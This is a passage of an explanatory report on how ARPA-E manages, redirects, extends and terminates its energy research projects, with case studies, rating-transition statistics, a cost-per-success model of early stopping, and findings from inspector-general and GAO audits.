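On average, ARPA-E increased a project's budget by $0.2 million, about 9 percent of the average award, and its length by half a year, perhaps a fifth of the typical length. These averages include some cuts, but Azoulay and colleagues found that ARPA-E was more likely to expand a project's budget or length than to reduce it.

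Goldstein and Kearney (2020) found in *Know when to fold 'em* that program directors changed timelines especially often, and that changes were more sensitive to poor performance than to strong. Program directors seem to have put more effort into dealing with problems than into building on success.

Goldstein and Kearney also found that projects whose budgets or timelines ARPA-E had cut were less likely to produce short-term results, such as papers and patents, than other projects that ended up about the same size. Program directors may have correctly picked weak projects to cut. But a cut can also hurt a project by forcing the team to abandon half-finished work, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

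### How long projects stayed in trouble

Program directors rated 55 percent of project quarters green, 38 percent yellow and 7 percent red. Only 9 percent of projects stayed green throughout, and 39 percent had at least one red quarter. Far fewer projects, about 6 percent, were terminated.

The National Academies also published a table of how ratings changed from one quarter to the next:

| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
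|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

In the first row, a red project had a 34 percent chance of moving to yellow or green by the next quarter, so the average stay in red was an estimated 1 ÷ 0.34, or about 2.9 quarters. That is nearly nine months, or a quarter of a three-year project. The same calculation gives 3.4 quarters for yellow and 4.5 for green.

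The true average stay in red was probably a bit shorter. Each row adds up to 100 percent without a column for projects that ended, so the table seems to cover only projects that continued for another quarter. Nearly all terminated projects were red when they ended, and including them would shorten the average. Even so, ARPA-E was clearly willing to be patient, since some projects had several red quarters in a row, recovered and ran to the end.

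Project ratings appear to have declined more often than they improved. Combining the table with the overall share of each color suggests that out of every 100 quarterly ratings, about 10 were followed by an improvement and 15 by a decline. The National Academies noted that ratings were more likely to improve than to get worse, which was true of yellow projects. Those had a 21 percent chance of turning green and an 8 percent chance of turning red. But there were many more green projects, which could only get worse. Many projects probably start out green because they haven't had time to miss a milestone, then fall behind as harder ones come due.

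### Three teams that changed direction

The National Academies studied ten projects in detail, and several of them changed substantially. The most dramatic change was at 24M, Chiang's company, which won $6 million from BEEST, the electric-vehicle battery program. 24M proposed a battery whose electrodes were a thick slurry that flowed through the cell. Within three months the team concluded that the slurry was more promising if it stayed in place. That design stored more energy than existing large lithium-ion cells and was much simpler to make.

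Chiang told Danielson, BEEST's program director, about the change, and ARPA-E agreed to new milestones. Chiang kept the change from almost everyone else, and for five years many people outside the company thought it was still working on a flow battery for cars. He later said the particular milestones had mattered less than the pressure to produce results.

If Danielson had held 24M to its original plan, the team would have had to keep working on an idea it no longer believed in or give up the money. However, the company thought its new battery would sell more easily for storing electricity on the grid, and BEEST was meant to improve electric cars. A program director who lets every team follow its best opportunity can end up with good projects that no longer serve the program's original purpose. In this case, 24M also got money from GRIDS, ARPA-E's program for grid storage.

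Smart Wires makes devices that clamp onto power lines and shift electricity away from crowded routes. It had to change its plans because a large partner that was designing the software left the project. The team could no longer meet its software milestones, however well the devices worked, so ARPA-E met with the team and rewrote all of them. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, tested 99 of the devices on about 20 miles of line. By 2014 the devices had run continuously for 21 months, and the test had shown that they could reduce the flow on a line by more than 2.5 percent.

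A Harvard team changed its plans at ARPA-E's request. The team had invented an extremely slippery coating and proposed to use it in oil pipelines and water systems. Those industries can take 20 years or more to adopt new technology, so ARPA-E asked the team to consider ten possible uses first. This took six months, a quarter of the original two-year project. The team settled on refrigerator coils, which weren't in its proposal, and founded a company to sell the coating. ARPA-E then paid for a third year of work on keeping ships' hulls clean.

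The National Academies lists all three as successful projects, mainly because they attracted private money. These cases therefore show that a change of direction can work, but not how often it does. The teams also reviewed and approved their own case studies, and probably would not have approved unflattering ones.

### Changes of program director

Many projects had to adjust to a new program director as well as new milestones. In the 2009–2015 records, 70 percent of projects changed program directors at least once, and 21 percent averaged at least one change every two years. Such turnover is hard to avoid when program directors serve three-year terms.

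The National Academies found no sign that changing program director harmed projects. After adjustment for organisation type and the project's initial budget and length, projects that changed program director were no more likely to end early or finish with a red rating, and no less likely to finish with a green one. They were more likely to lead to a patent application.

The result on patents may be misleading because the adjustment used each project's initial length rather than its final length. ARPA-E extended many projects, and a longer project has more time both to lose its program director and to apply for a patent. The results on ratings could miss harm caused by the handover, because the new program director gives the final rating and can change the milestones behind it.

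Still, ARPA-E tries to make handovers easier. Its technical contractors often stay with a project when the program director leaves. Foro Energy had three program directors and described the transitions as seamless, partly because one contractor worked on the project throughout. HRL's lead researcher was less comfortable, and worried that the new program director would not share the first one's strong interest in gallium nitride, the project's material.

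### How milestones can mislead

ARPA-E's records of milestone changes are incomplete. The database that the National Academies used shows when staff added or deleted a milestone, but it has no separate entry for changing one. If a program director lowered a battery's target from 400 to 300 watt-hours per kilogram, or gave the team six more months, the database might show no change. The true share of projects with altered milestones is therefore probably higher than 45 percent. Individual programs may have kept better records. In its case study of SWITCHES, the National Academies reported that staff documented and tracked changes rigorously.

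This makes the ratings harder to interpret. Lowering a target can turn a red project green without any improvement in the technology. That may be the right decision if the old target was unrealistic or no longer mattered, but a reader can't tell from the rating alone whether the change was a good decision or an attempt to make a struggling project look healthy. The program director who approves the new target also gives the rating, and may have recommended the project against the reviewers' advice.

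There is no direct evidence that program directors relaxed targets to protect their projects. Milestone changes and ratings were correlated, but the National Academies couldn't tell whether one caused the other because ARPA-E hadn't systematically recorded exactly why each milestone changed.

Foro Energy shows how a project can meet all its milestones and still be far from its original goal. The company proposed to use lasers to drill through hard rock for geothermal energy. After a demonstration for a customer, it asked for new milestones that put more emphasis on taking old wells out of service, a use closer to the market. ARPA-E questioned the reasons for the change before agreeing to it. Foro says it met every milestone, but when the National Academies reviewed the project, the company was still working on combining the laser with a drill bit. The National Academies called its achievements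 more evolutionary than revolutionary. The change may well have kept the company going, but anyone who looked only at the milestones would have overestimated its progress in geothermal drilling.

A team can also pass a test without having the ability it is supposed to measure. Envia Systems, a California battery company funded by ARPA-E, is close to a documented example. Scientific American's *New Energy-Dense Battery Could Enable Long-Distance Electric Cars* reported that Envia had announced, at ARPA-E's annual summit, a lithium-ion battery that stored 400 watt-hours per kilogram. That was about three times as much as the batteries then used in cars, according to Envia's own report to the California Energy Commission, *High Energy Density Lithium Batteries* (Lopez and Sinkula, 2019).

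A test that ARPA-E sponsored at a Navy laboratory supported Envia's claim. It measured between 378 and 418 watt-hours per kilogram, according to InterNano, a nanotechnology website. The laboratory discharged the cell over periods of roughly three to ten hours. It planned to test how well the cells lasted but had not yet done so.

The cells didn't last. General Motors couldn't reproduce the results and ended its contract with Envia in 2013. Green Car Reports' *Collapse of battery startup Envia* describes an outside test in which the cells met the target at first but had lost half their performance by 400 cycles. BEEST, which funded other companies' car batteries, had asked for 1,000 cycles with much smaller losses.

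Green Car Reports also says Envia bought the material for one of the electrodes from a Japanese company and passed it off as its own. Three former employees sued Envia and later dropped the case. Envia called the suit baseless in a statement quoted in Quartz's *A fraud suit against a once-celebrated Silicon Valley battery startup*.

The amount of energy in a new cell was a proxy for what ARPA-E wanted, a battery that would work in a car for years. The Navy's measurement was probably accurate, but it covered only one of the things a car battery has to do. It is unclear whether 400 watt-hours per kilogram was a formal milestone in Envia's award, or how the program director rated the result. The National Academies' analysis can't settle either question because ARPA-E provided its project data only in anonymous form.

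A milestone like those in the imaginary battery project, which required high energy density and a long life from the same cells, would have been much harder to pass and would have taken longer to check. At three hours for each charge and each discharge, 400 cycles take 100 days, so the problem could have been found about three months after the first good result. Quartz's *After a bad year, a fallen Silicon Valley startup is back* reports that Envia later got another $7.7 million from a research consortium of American carmakers, partly to deal with "voltage fade", a change in the battery's metal oxides as it charges and discharges.

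## Ending a project early

If neither a new plan nor more time seems likely to rescue a project, the program director can recommend that ARPA-E stop funding it. The agency has given itself wide powers to do this. In the 2009–2015 records, it used them to end between 6 and 11 percent of projects, and it let most projects in serious trouble continue.

### Who decides, and on what terms

A program director recommends ending a project, and the agency's director decides. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* (2020) describes a simpler process, in which the agency can quickly end a stalled project "at the manager's discretion". The difference may be small in practice. Program directors told the National Academies that they wanted the agency's director to trust their recommendations on both funding and terminating projects. Under the award terms, a third official, ARPA-E's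 grants officer, determines whether a team has missed a milestone.

ARPA-E's award terms are strict. HORNIG is a recent program for reactor fuels made from transuranic elements, the heavy elements left in used nuclear fuel. In its call for proposals, ARPA-E requires an "aggressive schedule of quantitative milestones", with some due every quarter. If a team misses any milestone, not just a go/no-go one, the agency may suspend or terminate the award.

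Most teams would miss at least one milestone in three years, giving ARPA-E grounds to end the project. A team with a 90 percent chance of meeting each of 12 quarterly milestones has only a 28 percent chance of meeting them all. A program director therefore can't rely on the clause to decide which projects to end. The clause mostly strengthens the agency's position when it asks a team to change its plans.

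ARPA-E oversees some awards more lightly. In its 2026 call for early-career researchers, it describes its oversight as agreed milestones, quarterly reports and visits. That description does not include go/no-go milestones or a right to terminate a project that misses them.

HORNIG's fuel projects are also much easier to stop because ARPA-E initially commits only the money for a first phase, whereas it normally sets aside the whole award at the start. Each project can last at most 36 months and must have a go/no-go milestone between months 18 and 24. ARPA-E then chooses which teams to fund for the second phase, based on their results and on how much money Congress has provided.

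Under this arrangement a project ends unless someone decides to continue it, so nobody has to make the case for killing it. The drawback is that a team can meet its milestone and still lose its funding, because other teams did better or the agency's budget shrank. (Cancelling awards for political reasons is a separate matter.)

### How many projects ARPA-E has stopped

The National Academies reported that ARPA-E ended 25 of 440 completed projects early (5.7 percent). But according to a footnote in the same chapter, only 234 of the 471 projects ARPA-E had started by the end of 2015 had finished. The most likely explanation is that the 440 includes projects that were still running.

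If the 5.7 percent figure counts projects that were still running, it is too low, since ARPA-E could still have ended some of them. Dividing the 25 projects ended early by the 234 finished projects gives 10.7 percent, but that is probably too high. A project stopped after one year counts as finished sooner than one that runs for three, so early stops are overrepresented among a young agency's finished projects. The true rate was probably between the two.

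The most common reason for ending a project early was that it missed its milestones. All but three of the terminated projects had a red rating in their last quarter. The National Academies did not explain the other three.

Most projects that received a red rating were not terminated, though. About 39 percent of projects had at least one red quarter, which would be 172 projects out of 440, or 91 out of 234. If 22 terminated projects ended on red, ARPA-E stopped between an eighth and a quarter of the projects that were ever rated red. The rest ran to their planned end or were still running when the records ended.

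In the early records, at least, ARPA-E was much more likely to give a struggling project another chance than to move its money elsewhere. That doesn't fit very well with the Department of Energy's budget request for fiscal 2026, where the department wrote that strict milestones allow "rapid reprioritization of Agency funds towards only the most promising technologies". Even so, ARPA-E had a reputation for ending projects. According to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy, the National Academies found that the department's office for energy efficiency and renewable energy had copied several of ARPA-E's practices, including ending weak projects early.

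At a House hearing in March 2024, Lane Genatowski, who directed ARPA-E until January 2021, gave a total of 1,569 projects (*Testimony of Lane Genatowski*, 2024). The testimony also lists the companies, licenses and patents that came out of them, but not the number of projects that ended early. If the earlier rate had held, that number would be roughly 90 to 170.

Frank Lucas, the chairman of the House science committee, thought ARPA-E cancelled too few projects. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas at Bridging the Valley of Death*, from the same hearing, he said "various stakeholders" had told him that the agency cancels only a small percentage of its projects. He said that "Cancellations mean you're taking risks", and took the low rate as a sign that ARPA-E selects projects too cautiously.

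A low cancellation rate is weak evidence that an agency is timid. An agency could choose very risky projects and cancel few because its staff prefer to redirect them, or because a three-year project has spent most of its money by the time its problems are clear. It could also raise its cancellation rate by cancelling good projects. In an earlier call for exploratory research, ARPA-E warned that "many will fail to progress". If that is right, most of its failures run to the end of their funding and aren't counted as cancellations. Lucas would learn more from the share of projects that missed their final targets.

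### Why not stop after two red quarters

The National Academies' committee thought it was better to let program directors use discretion in ending projects than to impose a fixed rule. The example it considered was a rule that would end any project that is red for two quarters in a row. Its main reason was that projects fall behind for reasons unrelated to the technology. If a lead researcher falls ill or has a family emergency, work may stop for months and then resume. A program director would know this, but the rule would end the project anyway. The rule would also have ended the projects that recovered after several red quarters in a row.

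The rule would have ended about 26 percent of all projects, more than twice the higher estimate of ARPA-E's actual termination rate. This figure multiplies the 39 percent of projects that were ever rated red by the 66 percent chance that one red rating was followed by another. It is rough, because some projects first turned red in their last quarter and others turned red more than once.

Many of those projects' ratings would have improved. A project that kept going after two red quarters in a row had a 56 percent chance of leaving red within the next two quarters, assuming the chance was the same each quarter. But a rating can improve because the target was made easier, and ARPA-E had already removed some of the worst cases, so the share of projects worth saving was probably smaller.

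A rule would also change the ratings. A program director who wanted to keep a project could mark it yellow in the second quarter. The project would then continue, and ARPA-E's record of it would be less accurate.

The committee's argument leaves out the main reason for having a rule, which is that a program director may be too attached to a project to end it. The director who recommends ending a project is often the one who picked it, so ending it means admitting a mistake. If this were a serious problem, projects that passed to a new program director should have ended early more often, since the new director had no mistake to admit. The National Academies found no such pattern, but with only 25 terminations to study, they could easily have missed one.

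As a compromise, two red quarters could trigger a decision about whether to continue the project, instead of ending it. The program director would have to explain in writing why it should continue, and a colleague who hadn't chosen the project would have to agree. That would protect the team with a sick researcher and still make it harder to let a hopeless project continue.

### What happened to projects that ARPA-E cut

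In *Know when to fold 'em*, Goldstein and Kearney treat the program director's powers to abandon, shrink or expand a project as "real options". In finance, a real option is the right, but not the obligation, to change an investment after making it.

ARPA-E's staff reacted more to poor results than to good ones, and they used their option to abandon projects. Azoulay and colleagues, who had an earlier version of the analysis, report that projects which missed major milestones were "far more likely to be terminated". Most projects rated red survived, but the ratings evidently influenced decisions to end projects.

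The projects that ARPA-E cut had lower output. For example, suppose one team is awarded $2 million and spends it all, while another is awarded $3 million but ARPA-E cuts the last million. Both end up as $2 million projects, but the second is less likely to have produced a paper or a patent.

The second project may already have been failing, or the cut may have caused the failure, for instance if the team had spent two years building equipment that it never got to use. These explanations have opposite implications for a funder.

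To tell whether projects fell behind because they were weak or because they were cut, a researcher would need cuts unrelated to how the projects were going. A sudden budget shortfall that hit some programs and not others might provide them. Failing that, it would help to know what each team had produced by the day of the cut. If the cut projects were already behind similar ones, the program directors were probably responding to a real weakness. A gap that opened only afterwards would suggest that the cut caused it, though a good program director might also have foreseen problems.

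Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management reduces the risk of a set of projects and, combined with bold selection, can make public research funding more productive. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that selection and management work best together, though they call the question unexplored. Their suggestion is plausible because being able to end a project early limits the money spent on a bad choice.

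However, terminations can't have saved ARPA-E much money. If each of the 25 stopped projects had an average award of $2.3 million and ended halfway through, the agency would have recovered about $29 million, or roughly 3 percent of the cost of 440 average projects. The average project's budget grew by $0.2 million net of cuts, which comes to $88 million across 440 projects, so ARPA-E probably spent more on expanding projects than it saved by ending them. If active management made the agency more productive in those years, most of the benefit must have come from redirecting and extending projects, or from the effect of the threat of termination on teams.

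### When stopping pays

An example shows the value of being able to stop a project early. Suppose a funder starts ten projects that each cost $1 million a year for three years. If each has a 10 percent chance of success, the funder can expect one success on average for its $30 million.

Now suppose it reviews every project after the first $1 million. The review passes 90 percent of the good projects, meaning those that would eventually succeed, and 40 percent of the bad ones. The first year costs $10 million. On average 0.9 good projects and 3.6 bad ones pass, and finishing those 4.5 projects costs another $9 million. The funder has spent $19 million for 0.9 expected successes, or about $21 million per success.

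The table compares this with some other reviews:

| Review | Good projects that pass | Bad projects that pass | Total cost | Expected successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | $30.0 million | 1.0 | $30.0 million |
| Informative, after $1 million | 90% | 40% | $19.0 million | 0.9 | $21.1 million |
| Weak, after $1 million | 70% | 60% | $22.2 million | 0.7 | $31.7 million |
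| Coin toss, after $1 million | 50% | 50% | $20.0 million | 0.5 | $40.0 million |
| Informative, after $2 million | 90% | 40% | $24.5 million | 0.9 | $27.2 million |

The weak review passes a larger share of good projects than bad ones, but the funder would still do better with no review. Each time the review stops a good project, the funder loses a success and wastes the $1 million it has already spent on that project. A review that passes 60 percent of bad projects has to pass more than 74 percent of good ones to break even.

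The same informative review saves much less after $2 million has been spent, because less money is left to save. A rougher review after the first year, passing 80 percent of good projects and 50 percent of bad ones, would result in a cost of about $26 million per success, which is less than with the better review a year later. ARPA-E's go/no-go milestones usually begin early in the second year, which is about the right time in this example. HORNIG's come when a team that spends evenly will have used between half and two-thirds of its money.

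The option to stop also lets a funder choose riskier projects. With the informative review, projects with a 7 percent chance of success cost the same per success as projects with a 10 percent chance do without it. This is the best argument for choosing risky projects and being willing to end them early.

But cost per success is the right measure only if the funder has other projects to spend the savings on. With $30 million and the informative review, it could start nearly 16 projects and expect 1.4 successes. If only ten teams in the world have ideas worth trying, the review saves $11 million but lowers the expected number of successes by 0.1. If a success is worth $1 billion, that is an expected loss of $100 million, which is much more than the savings.

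### The case for tolerating early failure

The economist Gustavo Manso argued in 2011 that the review affects what teams do, contrary to what this section has assumed so far. As the National Academies summarize his theory, a funder can pay for short-term results and end projects that fail if it wants steady improvement of a known technology, but it has to tolerate failure and wait longer if it wants people to explore something new.

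A battery team, for example, might have to pass a test at month 14 or lose its award. It could use a familiar electrode material, which has a 90 percent chance of passing but could never lead to more than a slightly better battery, or a new material, which has a 40 percent chance of passing and might transform the industry. The funder would prefer the new material, but a team with salaries to pay will probably choose the familiar one. If the project then passes its review, nobody will notice that the team gave up the chance of a much better battery.

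The effect needn't be large to matter. In the ten-project example, if fear of the informative review led teams to take fewer risks and lowered their chance of success from 10 percent to below 7 percent, each success would cost more than it would with no review.

The National Academies cite a related argument by another economist, Bengt Holmström, that managers should give measures of progress less weight in innovative work than in routine work, because in innovative work they are noisy. This makes Goldstein and Kearney's finding that ARPA-E reacts more to bad results than to good ones a little worrying, since a project may have a bad quarter by chance.

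The best-known evidence for tolerating early failure is a study by Azoulay, Manso and a colleague, which found that Howard Hughes scientists published more high-impact papers than similar scientists on NIH grants. Hughes funds "people, not projects", gives them years to show results and is forgiving if their first ideas don't work.

The study supports Manso's theory, but it doesn't test early termination. NIH, like most public funders, largely leaves scientists alone between the award and the decision on renewal. Hughes also differs from NIH in several ways, so its advantage could come from the freedom to change direction rather than from tolerance of failure. Biologists also naturally aim for high-impact papers, whereas ARPA-E wants technology that meets a cost target, which a brilliant scientist left alone might never pursue.

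Azoulay and colleagues reply differently, accepting that taking control away from researchers might be expected to hinder exploration. At ARPA-E, though, the control passes to a program director, who does much of the exploring by choosing an unfamiliar problem and backing several ways to solve it. If four of ten approaches fail in the first year, the program director has learned something about the problem and can put more effort into the other six. On this view, the program director's ability to tolerate failure is what matters, so they consider it pivotal to hire people with a taste for exploration.

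That is a reasonable account of how a program can explore even when each team in it has a fixed plan. It is less convincing about the teams. A program director with ten projects can easily accept the loss of one, but the researchers on that project can't, so they still have a reason to choose the familiar material. The program director can reduce the problem by rejecting unambitious proposals and setting milestones that a safe approach couldn't meet. It would also help if teams believed that an honest failure on a hard problem wouldn't end their funding.

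ARPA-E's record should reassure them somewhat, since most red projects survived. But the award terms are much harsher than the record, and an applicant is more likely to have read the terms. DARPA has swung between tolerance and strictness more than once. Azoulay and colleagues describe bets on the right people in the 1960s and go/no-go reviews under George Heilmeier in the 1970s, before the freedom of the 1990s and Tether's stricter milestones. Outsiders have seen too few of DARPA's records to tell which approach produced more.

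## What auditors found in ARPA-E's management of awards

A program director who funds a low-scoring project or ends a struggling one may have to justify the decision to people who know much less about the technology. Two bodies audit ARPA-E: the Department of Energy's (DOE's) inspector general, who looks for waste and misconduct in the department, and Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO).

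### What an auditor can check

An auditor can't tell whether a new battery chemistry deserved $3 million. But even when a decision rests on judgement, an auditor can check some of the facts around it:

- whether the program director wrote down a reason at the time
- whether anyone involved in the decision stood to gain from it
- whether the team spent the money on things the award allows
- whether another funder was already paying for the same work
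- whether the agency followed its own stated procedure.

These checks mostly guard against favoritism and careless spending, which are bigger risks when one person has as much influence as an ARPA-E program director. Passing or failing them doesn't show how well an agency chooses projects.

### The inspector general's 2011 audit

The DOE Office of Inspector General began the first audit in May 2010, when ARPA-E was still setting itself up. Auditors checked whether ARPA-E had reviewed 47 applications from its first four calls in the way each call described. They concluded in *The Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2011) that the agency had set suitable selection criteria and used them.

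The auditors were more critical of how ARPA-E managed projects after making the awards. About 30 percent of its projects had been running for a year or more, long enough for some to face go/no-go decisions, but the agency hadn't drafted a policy on ending projects. It had no written rules on how to verify a go/no-go milestone, how to decide whether to continue a project, or who had the authority to decide. ARPA-E replied that it verified these milestones at the quarterly reviews, but no policy described those reviews either. The auditors thought written rules were especially important because program directors serve short terms and might otherwise apply different standards.

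ARPA-E's monitoring policy was still an unapproved draft, and its site visits focused on the technology, with little attention to how teams handled money. An agency official explained that ARPA-E had to award its stimulus money by September 30, 2010, which left too little time to finish the policies.

The auditors also visited three recipients and questioned $280,387 of their costs. Most of this, $239,497, was overhead that one small business had claimed at a rate no independent party had reviewed. The other $40,890 was for direct costs, including meetings with bankers, a fee to appear on local television, and meals. ARPA-E's contracting officer disallowed $1,701 for the meals and accepted the other direct costs on the grounds that they helped bring the technology to market.

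The auditors still questioned the full amount. The contracting officer had explained the decision to them orally, after the recipients had spent the money. A department procurement official said that exceptions to the normal cost rules should be approved in advance and documented. The officer may well have been right about the costs, but without a written explanation from the time, the auditors couldn't tell whether ARPA-E had deliberately made an exception or had not noticed the spending.

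The DOE Office of Inspector General made five recommendations:

1. Finish the missing policies, including those on monitoring and termination.
2. Consult the department's procurement office about which costs of bringing technology to market are allowable.
3. Measure whether ARPA-E was spending as much on this as the law required.
4. Get a formal decision on the questioned costs and recover any that were not allowable.
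5. Tell recipients which costs they could claim.

ARPA-E agreed to all five and said that it had already written a termination policy, which was under legal review.

### Would private investors have paid?

By law, ARPA-E is meant to speed up advances that industry "by itself is not likely to undertake". GAO's *Department of Energy* (2012) examined whether private investors would have funded the 121 projects ARPA-E chose from 4,788 applicants in its first three rounds.

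For 91 of the 121 projects, nobody had yet demonstrated the basic concept in a laboratory. Six venture capital firms told GAO that they generally avoid unproven technology and products more than three years from the market, and 12 of the 13 award winners GAO interviewed expected to need at least three years. However, award winners had an obvious reason to say they needed public money.

The applicants that ARPA-E would have funded if it had had more money were a better test of whether private investors would have funded its projects. ARPA-E had identified 33 of these applicants, and GAO interviewed 22. By September 2011, only two had raised venture capital for work very similar to what they had proposed. GAO concluded that private investors alone probably could not have funded most ARPA-E projects.

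Only five of the 22 runners-up had asked private investors for money, and two of them got it, so private money may have been less scarce than two out of 22 suggests. Those five may have had the most marketable ideas, though. Four others found government or nonprofit money, but only after changing their proposals to focus more on basic science. GAO made a rare attempt to find out what happened to good proposals that ARPA-E didn't fund. It asked whether they had found money, but did not compare their technical results with those of the winners.

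GAO also asked all eight program directors how they chose projects. Several said they gave more weight to impact and technical merit than to the other two criteria, which fits Goldstein and Kearney's later analysis of the scores. One director had given smaller awards for batteries that were less likely to work but could store much more energy.

Before funding the 121 projects, ARPA-E cut the requested amount by at least 5 percent for 31 of them, saving $59 million. One team asked for nearly $5 million to demonstrate grid storage at almost full scale. ARPA-E gave the team $750,000 for smaller tests because the agency thought private investors could pay for the larger demonstration. GAO described these practices without criticising them.

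GAO's criticism was about application paperwork. Using a commercial database, GAO found that 18 of the 121 winners had received venture capital before their awards. Most of them had not explained in their applications why their investors wouldn't pay for the new work, so program directors had to spend time finding out. GAO recommended that ARPA-E give applicants a sample answer, ask for letters from investors, and check applicants' claims against a database. According to GAO, ARPA-E had adopted all three by March 2012, although the evidence GAO cites is a letter from ARPA-E.

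### The House hearing of January 24, 2012

GAO released its findings at a hearing of the House science committee's oversight subcommittee. The subcommittee's Republican chairman, Paul Broun, and the chairman of the full committee had asked for the review. Their staff had gone through GAO's working papers and reached a less favorable view of ARPA-E than GAO did.

Of the 18 companies with earlier venture capital, six were using ARPA-E's money for new technology, seven to advance earlier work, and five to speed up current work. The staff report attached to Broun's opening statement in *A Review of the Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2012) presented the last two groups as a concern. One company had told GAO that it would have received its next instalment of private money even without ARPA-E. The staff also quoted GAO's notes of a conversation with David Danielson, BEEST's program director,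 who said an award would cut a company's time to market from six years to one.

In the transcript of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *A Review of the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy* (2012), ARPA-E's director Arun Majumdar replied that the agency had never funded an idea that private investors had already funded. Democrats pointed out that the law requires ARPA-E to accelerate technology and excludes only what industry would do "by itself". Frank Rusco, who led GAO's review, called GAO's difference with the Republican staff "a matter of degree". The two sides mostly agreed on the facts but disagreed about whether getting a product to market five years sooner is a good use of public money, which an audit cannot settle.

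Even a factual question about duplicate funding could be hard for a non-specialist to answer. Beacon Power, which made flywheels for storing electricity, had received money from ARPA-E and another office in the department, as well as a federal loan guarantee, before it filed for bankruptcy. Representative Dana Rohrabacher asked whether the department had paid for the same work more than once. Majumdar said the other office's grant was for short bursts of power to keep the grid steady, while ARPA-E's was for storing energy for about an hour. Rohrabacher admitted he was not expert enough to judge the difference, and an auditor might have needed an independent engineer to judge it.

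Majumdar also testified under oath that nobody from the White House had contacted ARPA-E about which projects to select. The inspector general, Gregory Friedman, said the agency had now finalised its policies on monitoring and termination, but that his office had not confirmed the improvements ARPA-E reported. When asked, he said it was "absolutely" possible that some of the 100 or more awards his auditors hadn't examined had problems.

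### What later audits found

Auditors continued to find problems with recipients' spending. The DOE Office of Inspector General (2014) found that two of the eight recipients it examined had not obtained the independent audits they needed. The auditors questioned about $547,000 of the costs of one of these, a company with a $6.6 million award. According to FedScoop's *Energy IG finds unaudited projects, questionable spending at ARPA-E*, the company had tried to count $171,000 towards its share of the project's cost because five senior people were working for less than the market rate. It had apparently misunderstood what ARPA-E would accept.

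The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Followup on the Small Business Innovation Research and Small Business Technology Transfer* (2017) examined one ARPA-E award. The company had charged a fixed percentage of its employees' time instead of the hours on their timesheets, and had overcharged the agency by about $42,000.

All three audits of recipients' spending found something to question. But they covered only 12 ARPA-E recipients, too few to estimate how common such problems were across the agency. They are also weak evidence of the program directors' technical judgement, since a team can keep poor accounts and still build a good battery.

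ARPA-E did better on duplicate funding. In *Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy* (2022), GAO examined six programs on subjects that other parts of the Department of Energy also funded. In ATLANTIS, a program for floating wind turbines, reviewers had found possible overlap in three of 25 proposals. ARPA-E's review board turned down one and recommended the other two on condition that the teams remove the overlapping work. GAO made no recommendations. It could verify that the safeguard had worked in this case because the board had recorded its reasons.

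The most recent of these audits, the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Additional Action Would Assist the Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2026), was mainly about a rule that recipients must use U.S. manufacturing for products based on ARPA-E-funded inventions. Site visits are one way to check for unreported inventions. Since 2014, ARPA-E's policy had said program directors should normally visit each project at least twice a year, but the agency couldn't document any visits for nine of the 20 awards the auditors sampled.

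ARPA-E confirmed that it had made no visits to seven of the nine. It blamed the pandemic and the 2019 government shutdown, and said that visits were a low priority for some projects because they involved only software or computation. For the other two, staff said they had visited but had no record of the results. Skipping a visit to a software team may be sensible, but the policy included no exceptions and no instructions for documenting visits. ARPA-E has since added both to the policy.

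ARPA-E now has the kinds of policy it lacked in 2011, but its record-keeping was still a problem in 2026. In both years, the auditors said they were concerned because the people overseeing the projects don't stay long.

### What the audits did not test

None of these six reviews appears to have tested whether program directors chose or ended the right projects. The 2011 auditors checked whether ARPA-E reviewed applications as promised, but apparently not whether program directors had good reasons to depart from the scores. They also asked for a termination policy, but the later reviews don't report checking whether program directors followed it when they ended a project or let one continue after it missed a go/no-go milestone.

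The reviews also don't report any test of whether program directors had conflicts of interest. The financial disclosures that ARPA-E requires can reveal that a program director owns shares in an applicant, but not that the applicant is an old friend. According to GAO, program directors also nominate the outside reviewers, so one who wanted to favor an applicant could nominate sympathetic reviewers instead of overriding their scores. A study that only counted overrides would miss this, though there is no evidence that anyone at ARPA-E has done it.

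The 2017 audit mentions that a 2012 audit had confirmed allegations of conflicts of interest in how the department selected small-business awards, though it doesn't link them to ARPA-E. The campaign group POGO investigated the DARPA director's ties to a family business that was a DARPA contractor. In 2011 the Pentagon's inspector general began auditing how DARPA selected, awarded and administered its contracts and grants.

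### Records that would defend an override or a stop

The auditors' complaints about missing records match the gap that the National Academies found in ARPA-E's reasons for changing milestones. Together, these findings suggest that a program director should write down at least the following, at the time of each decision:

| Decision | What to record |
|---|---|
| Fund a lower-scored project | Which criticisms the program director rejects and why, which higher-scored proposals lose out, any changes to the budget or scope, and any disagreement on the review board |
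| Change a milestone | The old and new targets and dates, who asked for the change, and the evidence behind it |
| Continue after a missed go/no-go milestone | The cause of the miss, the reason to expect a recovery, and the result that would end the project |
| End a project | The agreed milestone, the measured result, who verified it, the alternatives considered, the team's reply, and who made the final decision |

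Each record should also state whether anyone involved had a conflict of interest, and what they did about it.

These notes can be short. For the imaginary battery project whose cells lasted 60 cycles instead of 100, the program director might write: "Outside laboratory opened four failed cells. All had leaking seals; electrodes undamaged. Team will fit new seals and retest by month 17. If the cells still fail before 100 cycles, recommend ending the project." This note would let an auditor see why the project continued and give a new program director a clear test to apply. It would also make it harder for the original program director to keep delaying a decision. Majumdar told the 2012 hearing that program directors are "personally invested in every project they manage". That probably helps the teams, but it could make ending a project painful.

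ARPA-E staff already write quarterly memoranda, so these notes wouldn't need a new system. But if only overrides required a written defence, program directors would have a reason to follow the scores to avoid extra work and the risk of criticism. The agency could prevent this by asking for the same short note on every selection, including high-scoring ones, and on every decision to continue a project with a red rating.

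The notes could also include a forecast, such as a 30 percent chance that the project will meet its final target. One program director manages too few projects for the forecasts to show much about the director's judgement. But across several hundred projects, ARPA-E could check whether about 30 percent of those given a 30 percent chance succeeded, and whether program directors' forecasts predicted success better than reviewers' scores.

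## Failed projects and the attempts to abolish ARPA-E

ARPA-E's staff expect many of their projects to fail, and the agency depends on Congress for new money every year. Since 2017 the White House has asked Congress six times to abolish the agency or cut its budget by more than 40 percent. Congress has never agreed to close the agency, but it cut the budget by about a quarter in fiscal 2026.

### Six budget requests

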